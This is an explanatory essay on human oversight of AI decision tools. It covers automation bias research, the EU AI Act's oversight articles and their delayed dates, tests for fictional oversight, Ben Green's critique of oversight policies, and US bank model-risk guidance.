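Suppose a CT tool misclassifies 50 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists working without it misclassify 60. Working with it, they correct 30 of its 50 errors but wrongly overrule it on 15 scans that it had classified correctly. That leaves 20 of the tool's errors and adds 15 new ones, for a total of 35, which is fewer than the tool or the radiologists make alone. If they wrongly overrule it on 35 scans instead, the total is 55. The department could then truthfully report that its radiologists catch 60% of the tool's errors, although it would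 make fewer mistakes by accepting all the tool's classifications. A real comparison would also have to weight the errors, since a missed bleed usually harms a patient more than a false alarm.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they cause harm. *Systemic oversight* examines many outputs over weeks or months and changes the system, or the way staff work with it, to prevent future harm. *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts.

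One of their examples is a hiring tool that transcribes video interviews and scores the applicants. Poor audio makes the transcripts worse, especially for non-native English speakers, and can lower applicants' scores. A hiring manager can notice a garbled transcript and make her own judgement of that applicant. A technician can compare groups to see whether non-native speakers generally score lower, and a compliance officer assesses whether any difference is unfair. When the researchers wrote down who was responsible for what, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

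The table adapts their example of a department that uses AI to look for bleeding on head CT scans. The exact division of duties would vary between hospitals.

| Role and layer | Sees | May do | Must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting radiologist (real-time) | The scan, the tool's flag and confidence score, the patient's history | Ignore or override the flag, seek a second opinion, alert the stroke team | Wrong flags to the senior radiologist, urgent findings to the treating doctors |
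| Senior radiologist (systemic) | Samples of past cases, clusters of overrides | Re-read cases, change reading protocols and training | Recurring errors to the clinical lead |
| Clinical safety officer (systemic) | Rates of alerts, false alarms and misses, incident reports | Open an investigation, recommend limits on the tool | Falling performance and near misses to the clinical lead |
| Clinical lead, with a governance committee (systemic) | Findings from the senior radiologist and safety officer | Limit the tool to certain patients or suspend it | Faults to the vendor and the hospital's digital team |
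| Compliance officer (compliance) | Audit findings, patient claims, the uses for which the tool has approval | Demand evidence, require retraining or other corrections | Breaches to the regulator |

The layers of oversight depend on one another for information. Suppose the tool often misses bleeding in patients who have recently had brain surgery. Each of 12 radiologists reads eight such scans a month and corrects one miss, which looks like bad luck. The safety officer could see 12 misses in 96 scans, but only if the radiologists reported the ones they had corrected. A busy radiologist has little reason to do that once her patient is safe.

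The table also shows a gap in authority. If the tool starts failing on every scan at three in the morning, the radiologist can ignore its flags, but she cannot stop it from reordering the list for her colleagues, so the hospital needs someone on call who can switch it off.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes part of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, and divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the means of oversight or tell the deployer which measures to take. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system safely and stay aware of automation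 bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Under Article 26, a deployer such as a bank or hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers.

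The two articles cover causal power and epistemic access fairly well but contain much less about the other two conditions, self-control and intentions. Neither mentions fatigue, boredom or production targets, although a regulator could read the duty to support overseers as covering some of these. Sterz and colleagues read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as setting a minimum standard for the measures. The Act does not quantify that standard, and Gaube and colleagues warn that regulators will find compliance hard to test.

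The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, for example when software compares faces on a station camera with a watchlist. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks let fewer errors through. If two people each wrongly accept one false match in five, both will accept about one in 25 when they judge independently, but one in five when the second follows the first. The exception is wide, because EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum work, the fields that include many of the likeliest users of such systems.

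Article 2 excludes from the Act systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army that deploys a targeting aid therefore has no duties under Article 14 or 26, though the laws of war or its own rules may impose others. If a police force later adopts the same software for ordinary law enforcement, the exclusion does not cover that use.

### Which duties apply now

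As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains them. The preamble to this amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The table combines the amendment's dates with those in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

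| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses on the Act's own high-risk list, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even without a redesign | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

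One hospital may therefore face two deadlines. The Act's list includes emergency patient triage, so the invented triage network would probably come under the rules in December 2027. The CT tool is a medical device, and the National Law Review places medical devices among the product-based systems with the later deadline. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for such products where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

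The Act's literacy duty is the closest thing to an oversight duty that already applies to deployers generally, and the amendment weakened it. Deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not "guarantee any specific level" of it. Enforcement may also be uneven, because it depends on each country having set up its supervisory authority, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out. A hospital that waits for the law would use its CT tool for well over a year with no duty under the Act to name someone who can stop it.

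### Fictional oversight and how to detect it

A hospital could complete the entire radiology table and still have no oversight. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term *fictional human oversight* for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer cannot in practice make an independent judgement. The reviewer may have no time, no access to the underlying evidence, or no authority to change anything.

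Some critics suspect that this is the normal case. Sterz and colleagues discuss Ben Green, who examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. On this view, a human reviewer mainly makes a flawed system look legitimate. Gaube and colleagues add that the reviewer may become a scapegoat when the system fails. Critics also find it ironic that organisations buy AI to outperform human experts and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

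The CT example weakens the irony. The radiologists were less accurate than the tool but still improved on it, because they made mistakes on different scans. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught the errors of automated systems, though they call the overall evidence mixed. The critics have not shown that oversight can never work, but they have given good reason to demand proof that it does from any organisation that relies on it.

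Kasneci and Kasneci propose several measurements, including the average review time per case, the rates of override and escalation, and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch. A review time of four seconds shows that nobody read a complex file, but ten minutes doesn't show that somebody did, because the reviewer may have left the file open while away. Override rates are also ambiguous. If radiologists change 1% of outputs, the tool may be excellent, or they may be approving outputs without checking them.

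Planted errors are more informative. Over several months, the hospital could mix 50 old scans, each with a known diagnosis and a wrong output, into the radiologists' lists, and remove them before they affect any patient's care. If the radiologists catch 40, the detection rate is 80%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. If they catch five, the oversight is largely ineffective, however long they spend on each scan. The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, because absurd errors would be easy to spot.

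Such a test shows whether reviewers notice errors, but not whether they can act on them. To check that, the hospital could trace 20 real overrides and see whether the patient's treatment changed. It could also check whether anyone replied to the last few complaints about the tool, or altered or restricted the tool in response. If nobody has ever suspended the tool, a drill would show whether the person on call knows how to, and whether the department can work without it for an hour.

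Green wants organisations to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. If a hospital plants 50 errors in a trial of a scan-reading tool and its radiologists catch only five, appointing one of them as overseer would do little except determine who is blamed for mistakes. The hospital would do better to have the radiologists read every scan before they see the tool's output, or not to buy the tool.

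## How well people detect wrong AI outputs

A hospital can plant errors in its radiologists' lists and measure how many they catch. Researchers have run similar tests on doctors, army cadets and members of the public. People resisted between about two and nine in ten wrong outputs, depending on the conditions.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. People can fall short of this through *automation bias*, which is deferring to a machine when other evidence contradicts it, or *algorithm aversion*, which is rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable.

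### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Accepting a wrong output is a sign of automation bias when the person fails to look for available evidence against it, or sees that evidence and dismisses it. Suppose a CT tool's "no bleeding" results are right 99% of the time, and a doctor accepts one for a patient who turns out to be bleeding. If no radiologist could have seen the bleed on the scan and the patient had no symptoms of one, the doctor made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. If the bleed was plain to see and she didn't look, or she looked and talked herself out of it, that is automation bias.

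Experimenters therefore need to know what a person would have decided without the machine. The pathology paper *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure, proposed by Kate Goddard and colleagues in 2012, that counts the cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to follow wrong advice. The measure captures *errors of commission*, in which people act on a wrong output, but not *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Errors of omission may be just as common in a hospital or a control room.

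### What a catch rate does to the final decisions

Suppose an agency's software makes 1,000 recommendations on whether to pay a benefit, and 100 of them are wrong. Suppose also that a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly rejects 5% of the 900 right ones. She approves 855 right recommendations and 40 wrong ones, so 4.5% of her approvals are wrong. If she catches only 20% of the wrong ones, 80 of her 935 approvals are wrong, or 8.6%.

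| | No review | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 1,000 | 895 | 935 |
| Wrong ones among them | 100 (10%) | 40 (4.5%) | 80 (8.6%) |
| Right ones rejected | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Total mistakes if a rejection reverses the decision | 100 | 85 | 125 |

The weaker reviewer lowers the error rate among approved cases from 10% to 8.6%. But like the radiologists who overruled the CT tool too often, she adds more mistakes than she removes, catching 20 errors and turning 45 right decisions into wrong ones. Review reduces the total only if

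c × e > r × (1 − e)

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer catches, and r is the share of right ones that she rejects. With the figures above, she has to catch more than 45% to be of any use.

The condition gets harder to meet as software improves. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who still rejects 5% of the right ones will introduce about 50 errors, more than she can offset by catching all 10 of the software's. An agency can avoid most of this damage by sending rejected cases to a second person instead of reversing them at once. Wrong rejections then take time and may delay somebody's benefit, but they need not change the outcome.

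### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Writers on military AI often use the case to illustrate automation bias. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls that bias a primary cause. She says that the ship's Aegis combat system marked the airliner with a fighter jet icon, and that the crew believed it despite hard data to the contrary, such as the aircraft's size.

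Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the same case to illustrate the opposite failure. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

The US Navy's 1988 inquiry mostly supports this second reading. It found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending towards them. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack. A wrong label may have started the mistake, so automation bias could be part of the explanation. But people who trusted the machine too much would have believed its altitude data. Confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting evidence to fit existing beliefs, explains more of what happened, and a warning to be more sceptical of computers would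 not have saved the aircraft.

### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI's help. To combine results from different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

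People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Nearly all the experiments left the final decision to the person, so this shortfall came largely from people rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. When the same researchers tested how well each could identify birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. This is a problem for oversight, because organisations usually buy AI for tasks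 it does better than their staff.

The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. The update draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second result is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI alone. Still, there is no sign that better models have made people better at judging when to follow them.

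### Identifying aircraft with a fallible adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people react to a single piece of wrong advice, which averages over whole tasks do not show. The study involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer.

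The researchers scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The lowest scorers changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but a changed answer is only a sign of influence. The highest scorers may have been better at spotting bad advice or just less willing to change their minds.

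In a 2025 follow-up, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets switched in 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

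The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that it was still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is the one an organisation would want if operators are meant to rely more on tested systems than on untested ones.

The experiment cannot show that military training made the cadets less likely than the civilians to follow bad advice, because the groups differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, and people who can do a task have less reason to defer to advice. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the test three years later. Both groups failed to follow good advice about equally often.

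### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

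Research on language models began with a different worry, that doctors would ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of their participants access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

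Newer trials have partly changed that picture. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its advice before or after forming their own opinion. They still showed no clear advantage over the AI working alone.

These trials measured the effect of AI advice in general. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that isolated the effect of wrong advice. The researchers recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but was not told to use them. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three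 of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

A trial with pathologists is more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The researchers classed only 12 readings as harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the error in the other 108, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without any help. Even so, harm in 12 of 5,264 readings is a small drawback if the model improves the rest, and the researchers found that improvements were more common than losses.

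The Pakistani trial and the mammogram experiment probably exaggerate the harm that doctors would do in ordinary practice, because the advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. They are better evidence of what happens when a system does fail. People might also check less well when errors are as rare as they are in practice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

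### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing people why the system reached its output made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove this effect. In the 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without them. But the researchers call this comparison exploratory, and those with explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways.

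Averages like these can hide two opposing effects. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI tool's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

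Physicians adopted the tool's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. The table shows how these rates varied with their view of the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the tool | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, tool right: adopted the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
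| Physician right, tool wrong: kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Citations made physicians more willing to change their minds, whether or not they should have. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may account for some of the gap. But the pattern makes sense. A citation that fails to support an answer is a useful warning, which physicians heeded, but they get no such warning when a citation seems to support a wrong answer.

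The published counts also imply that the tool alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians' accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points when they used the tool but remained about five points below the tool's own, which fits the meta-analyses well. The results favour screen designs that show sources a reviewer can open and check. They also favour measuring what reviewers do when a source looks right but the answer is wrong.

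### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Laboratory participants have little at stake and usually see only what the experimenter shows them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test in a real office, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016 the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most families. The highest-risk cases also carried a "mandatory" flag, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. A software fault then made some of the scores wrong, and nobody noticed for some time.

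De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake, a modest difference. They still followed most of the mistaken flags, though they did not know that anything was wrong with the software.

Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Of the families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Where the correct score would have triggered the flag, they investigated at roughly the same rate however low the displayed score was. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in the 11 to 15 range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests they were right to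 investigate. These workers were avoiding errors of omission, which most experiments do not measure.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the office helped. Workers had heard the call themselves, had learned the job before the score existed, and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information that the faulty calculation had missed. The researchers could not test these features separately, but access to the records is an especially convincing explanation because it gave workers evidence that the fault had not affected.

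A randomised trial of a similar tool in another US county supports the idea that such workers can use a score without deferring to it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on 4,681 cases. Teams of about five workers could consult the score for a random selection of families, and hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in that group. The teams did not simply investigate more high-scoring families. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers used simulation to conclude that people and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. The trial also did not test how teams respond to a faulty score, but it did measure what happened to children, as few experiments on oversight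 do.

### Loss of skill

When the Allegheny workers retire, their replacements may not have the same earlier training. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool arrives will be able to spot its errors. The mammogram experiment gives some reason for concern, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners. A hospital whose trainees always read scans with AI might produce fewer radiologists who can resist its wrong suggestions.

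Direct evidence is still scarce. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for marking possible growths during colonoscopy. When doctors worked without the tool, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within months and in doctors who had trained without AI.

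Most experiments on human checking last an hour or two, so they cannot detect whether reviewers get worse at catching errors over the years. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the year a system arrives may catch fewer five years later. An organisation would find out only if it repeated its tests and had staff do some of the work unaided.

### Ben Green's argument against human oversight policies

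Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) draws a severe conclusion from evidence of this kind. Of the 41 policy documents he examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. His argument against all of them runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the understanding that people will catch the errors and biases.
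2. People cannot reliably do that.
3. So the policies do not protect the public from the harm that algorithms cause.
4. They do make the algorithms look safe, and they move the blame for failures from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it.
5. So the policies legitimise flawed systems, and governments should stop relying on them for protection.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Green cites research on London police officers who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. He also cites American judges who often overrode risk scores, but mostly to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. He adds that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify.

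The evidence is uneven for the usual reply that performance depends on training, time and task design, all of which an organisation can change. The West Point cadets' results suggest that training may help, but the cadets differed from the civilians in too many other ways to be sure. The Pakistani doctors still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training, which shows that such training is not enough. Their trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the research on time as ambiguous, with effects that seem to vary from task to task.

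The evidence for task design is better. The child-welfare workers had information that did not pass through the algorithm, and they used it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, joint results were better in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task than in those where both did the whole task, though this comparison too is exploratory. Having people record their own answer first does not always stop them from abandoning it for a wrong one. The dermatologists still gave up about a third of their right answers when the tool was wrong. But recording answers first does let an organisation count how often this happens.

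Some reviewers do catch errors that matter, so Green's second premise is too strong as a general claim. It is still a sensible default, because a government that has not tested its own reviewers has no good reason to assume that they catch such errors.

He also argues that if officials do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or, if they cannot, stop using it. This argument works well for systems with known faults. The Detroit police chief admitted that his force's facial recognition was wrong 96% of the time, and no reviewer could make that a sound basis for arrests. The argument is less useful when nobody knows about the faults. Allegheny County had no reason to withdraw its tool until it discovered the miscalculated scores, and until then the workers' judgement was children's main protection.

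The claim about blame does not depend on how many errors people catch. After a false match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers had been careless, but they had not chosen the software. A more careful detective could have refused to act on that match but could not have stopped the force from using the system the next day.

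## Effective challenge: the power to question a system and change it

An *override* is a decision to reject a system's output in one case, as when a detective refuses to act on a false match. Changing the system itself takes *effective challenge*, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to bring the change about. A *veto* stops an organisation from using the system, temporarily or permanently. In an *appeal*, the person affected by a decision asks somebody to reconsider it.

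Suppose a town renames some of its streets, and a bank's credit model wrongly treats the new addresses as house moves, lowering the scores of applicants who live there. The table shows how people would use each power in response.

| Power | Who uses it | In the bank | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Loan officer | Approves one applicant whose score is too low | Officers act on outputs they know to be wrong |
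| Challenge | Model reviewers | Trace the fault and have the developers fix it | The error recurs in every similar case |
| Veto | Senior manager | Suspends refusals based on the score until the fix works | People go on losing loans while the review runs |
| Appeal | Applicant | Points out that she has lived in the same house for 12 years | The bank misses facts that only she knows |

An organisation needs all four because none can replace another. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by assuming that people earned their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts. In 2017 a tribunal hearing appeals repeatedly ruled that this method could not prove a debt. The department did not contest those rulings in a higher court but kept using the method, and the government conceded that it was unlawful only in November 2019. The scheme wrongly claimed money from more than 400,000 people.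 Some of them had won their appeals, but nobody with the power to change the system had to act on the result.

### The template from banking

Banks have the most developed rules for challenging models, since a bad model can cost them a lot of money. Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), made effective challenge a guiding principle of their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. They held that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

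Incentives are a problem because the people who know a model best often benefit from its mistakes. A lending team will complain if a model overstates the risk of default and loses the team customers, but it has much less reason to complain if the model understates the risk and helps it meet its targets. The regulators therefore wanted people with no stake in the result to do most of the validation, and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

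Competence means understanding both the mathematics and the business. A reviewer who knows neural networks but has never seen a loan file could easily miss the renamed streets. The developer can answer questions, but the regulators warned against relying only on the developer's answers.

Influence means that reviewers can take a finding to somebody senior enough to act on it. Under SR 11-7, a bank should reject a model whose faults are too serious to fix, so a reviewer's findings can stop a model from being used. The Federal Reserve and OCC also proposed a good test of influence, which is whether the bank has a record of cases in which it changed a model, or its use of one, because of a review. Any hospital or welfare agency could apply the same test to itself. If nobody can name such a case, the reviewers have no influence, unless the systems have been so good that they needed no changes.

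### The looser guidance of 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), or SR 26-2. Under the new guidance, challengers need suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. It omits most of the earlier detail on pay and reporting lines. The quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is, however the bank is organised. The change is smaller than it may seem, because the 2011 text already judged independence by "actions and outcomes".

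The new text also states that regulators will not issue supervisory criticism to a bank for failing to comply with it. This partly repeats the regulators' 2021 rule on guidance in general. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that its practices are unsafe or unsound. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that regulators now expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion.

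There is a reasonable case for loosening the rules. Orrick reports complaints that the 2011 guidance was applied more rigidly than its drafters intended, especially at small community banks. A bank that revalidates a forecast of branch visitors every year has less time to check the model that decides who gets a mortgage. Under SR 26-2, the effort spent validating a model should depend on how much the model matters and how likely it is to go wrong. A separate validation department also does not guarantee effective challenge, since its staff may approve whatever they are sent.

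The main objection is that reviewers lose influence. When the head of lending wants a model running by Monday, a reviewer who objects has more influence if she can add that the bank's supervisors will ask about it. An explicit promise of no criticism weakens that influence. Separate reporting lines are also easier to check. An outsider can do so in an afternoon, whereas a review's lack of rigour may become clear only after a large loss.

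More seriously, SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not a language model that reads the same applications and drafts a recommendation, although the language model may be harder to explain and affect the applicant just as much. Banks must govern such tools through their general risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, says the agencies will ask banks how they use AI, which may lead to further guidance.

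The looser approach seems sensible for small banks with simple models but hard to defend for language models that influence credit decisions. An organisation outside banking that wants a template would benefit from combining the two texts, because the 2026 definition of challenge is clearer, while the 2011 guidance covers how to make a challenge succeed in much more detail.

### What reviewers can establish about an opaque model

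Both versions divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Suppose a bank uses an opaque network to predict whether a borrower will default within two years.

A review of *conceptual soundness* checks whether the design suits the job. Reviewers can examine what the network predicts, which data it learned from, and which kinds of customer those data leave out, all without reading its parameters. At this stage a hospital might have noticed that the pneumonia model was the wrong basis for deciding whom to send home. Reviewers can also change one input slightly and watch the result. If one extra month at an address cuts the predicted risk from 19% to 4%, something is probably wrong with the network or the address data. SR 26-2 accepts that measures of interpretability, or a comparison with other models, may be more practical than evaluating a model's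 theory. Such tests show only how the network behaves on the cases that reviewers try.

*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened, and it works as well on an opaque network as on a two-line formula. If the network gives 2,000 borrowers an average default risk of 5%, about 100 of them should default. That number would typically vary by about 10 either way by chance, so 160 defaults would be strong evidence that the network underestimates risk, or that a recession has hit many borrowers at once. But the bank has to wait two years for the full result, and it sees outcomes only for people it lent to. If the network wrongly refuses nurses who work night shifts, the bank will never detect the error from default figures, because those nurses have no loans to repay.

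*Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the network still works as intended and whether the inputs, customers and use still resemble those the bank tested. It can reveal problems long before any loan goes bad. For example, if the share of applicants in one town with a recent change of address jumps from 2% to 30% in a month, somebody should find out why. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to verify that data inputs stay accurate and that the code works as it should. Such checks might have exposed Allegheny County's miscalculated child-welfare scores much earlier. The regulators also recommended comparing a model with an alternative, but warned against relying too much on a close match; two networks trained on the same faulty records may agree perfectly.

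Together, these checks are enough to decide whether the bank should keep using the network, and often what to fix, even though none of them explains why it refused a particular applicant.

### What override records reveal

Overrides are an easy source of evidence for challengers, if somebody collects them. Under SR 11-7, banks were to analyse the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently did better than the model, was often a sign that the model needed revision. Orrick lists override analysis among the topics that SR 26-2 no longer discusses in detail, so a bank must now decide for itself whether to continue it.

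Suppose the network recommends refusing 1,000 applicants with an average predicted risk of 15%. Two branches handle 500 each, and their officers may approve a loan anyway if they give a reason.

| | North branch | South branch |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 500 | 500 |
| Loans approved anyway | 60 | 2 |
| Defaults to expect at 15% risk | 9 | 0.3 |
| Actual defaults | 3 | 0 |

The bank's overall override rate of 6.2% looks healthy but conceals two problems. In the North branch, only three of the 60 borrowers defaulted. If the network's estimates were right, a result that good would occur less than 2% of the time, so the officers probably have information that the network lacks. The bank should read their reasons. If 41 of the 60 mention a renamed street, the reviewers have found the fault and can have it fixed for every branch.

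The South branch's officers overrode only two refusals in 500. If their applicants resemble the North's, they have probably turned away dozens of people who deserved a loan. But there may be an innocent explanation. For example, perhaps no street near the branch changed its name. The bank could find out by giving the South's officers 50 of the North's old files, with the final decisions removed. If they again approve almost nobody the network would refuse, they are passing on its recommendations without judging them. The cause may be as simple as an override form that takes 20 minutes to fill in.

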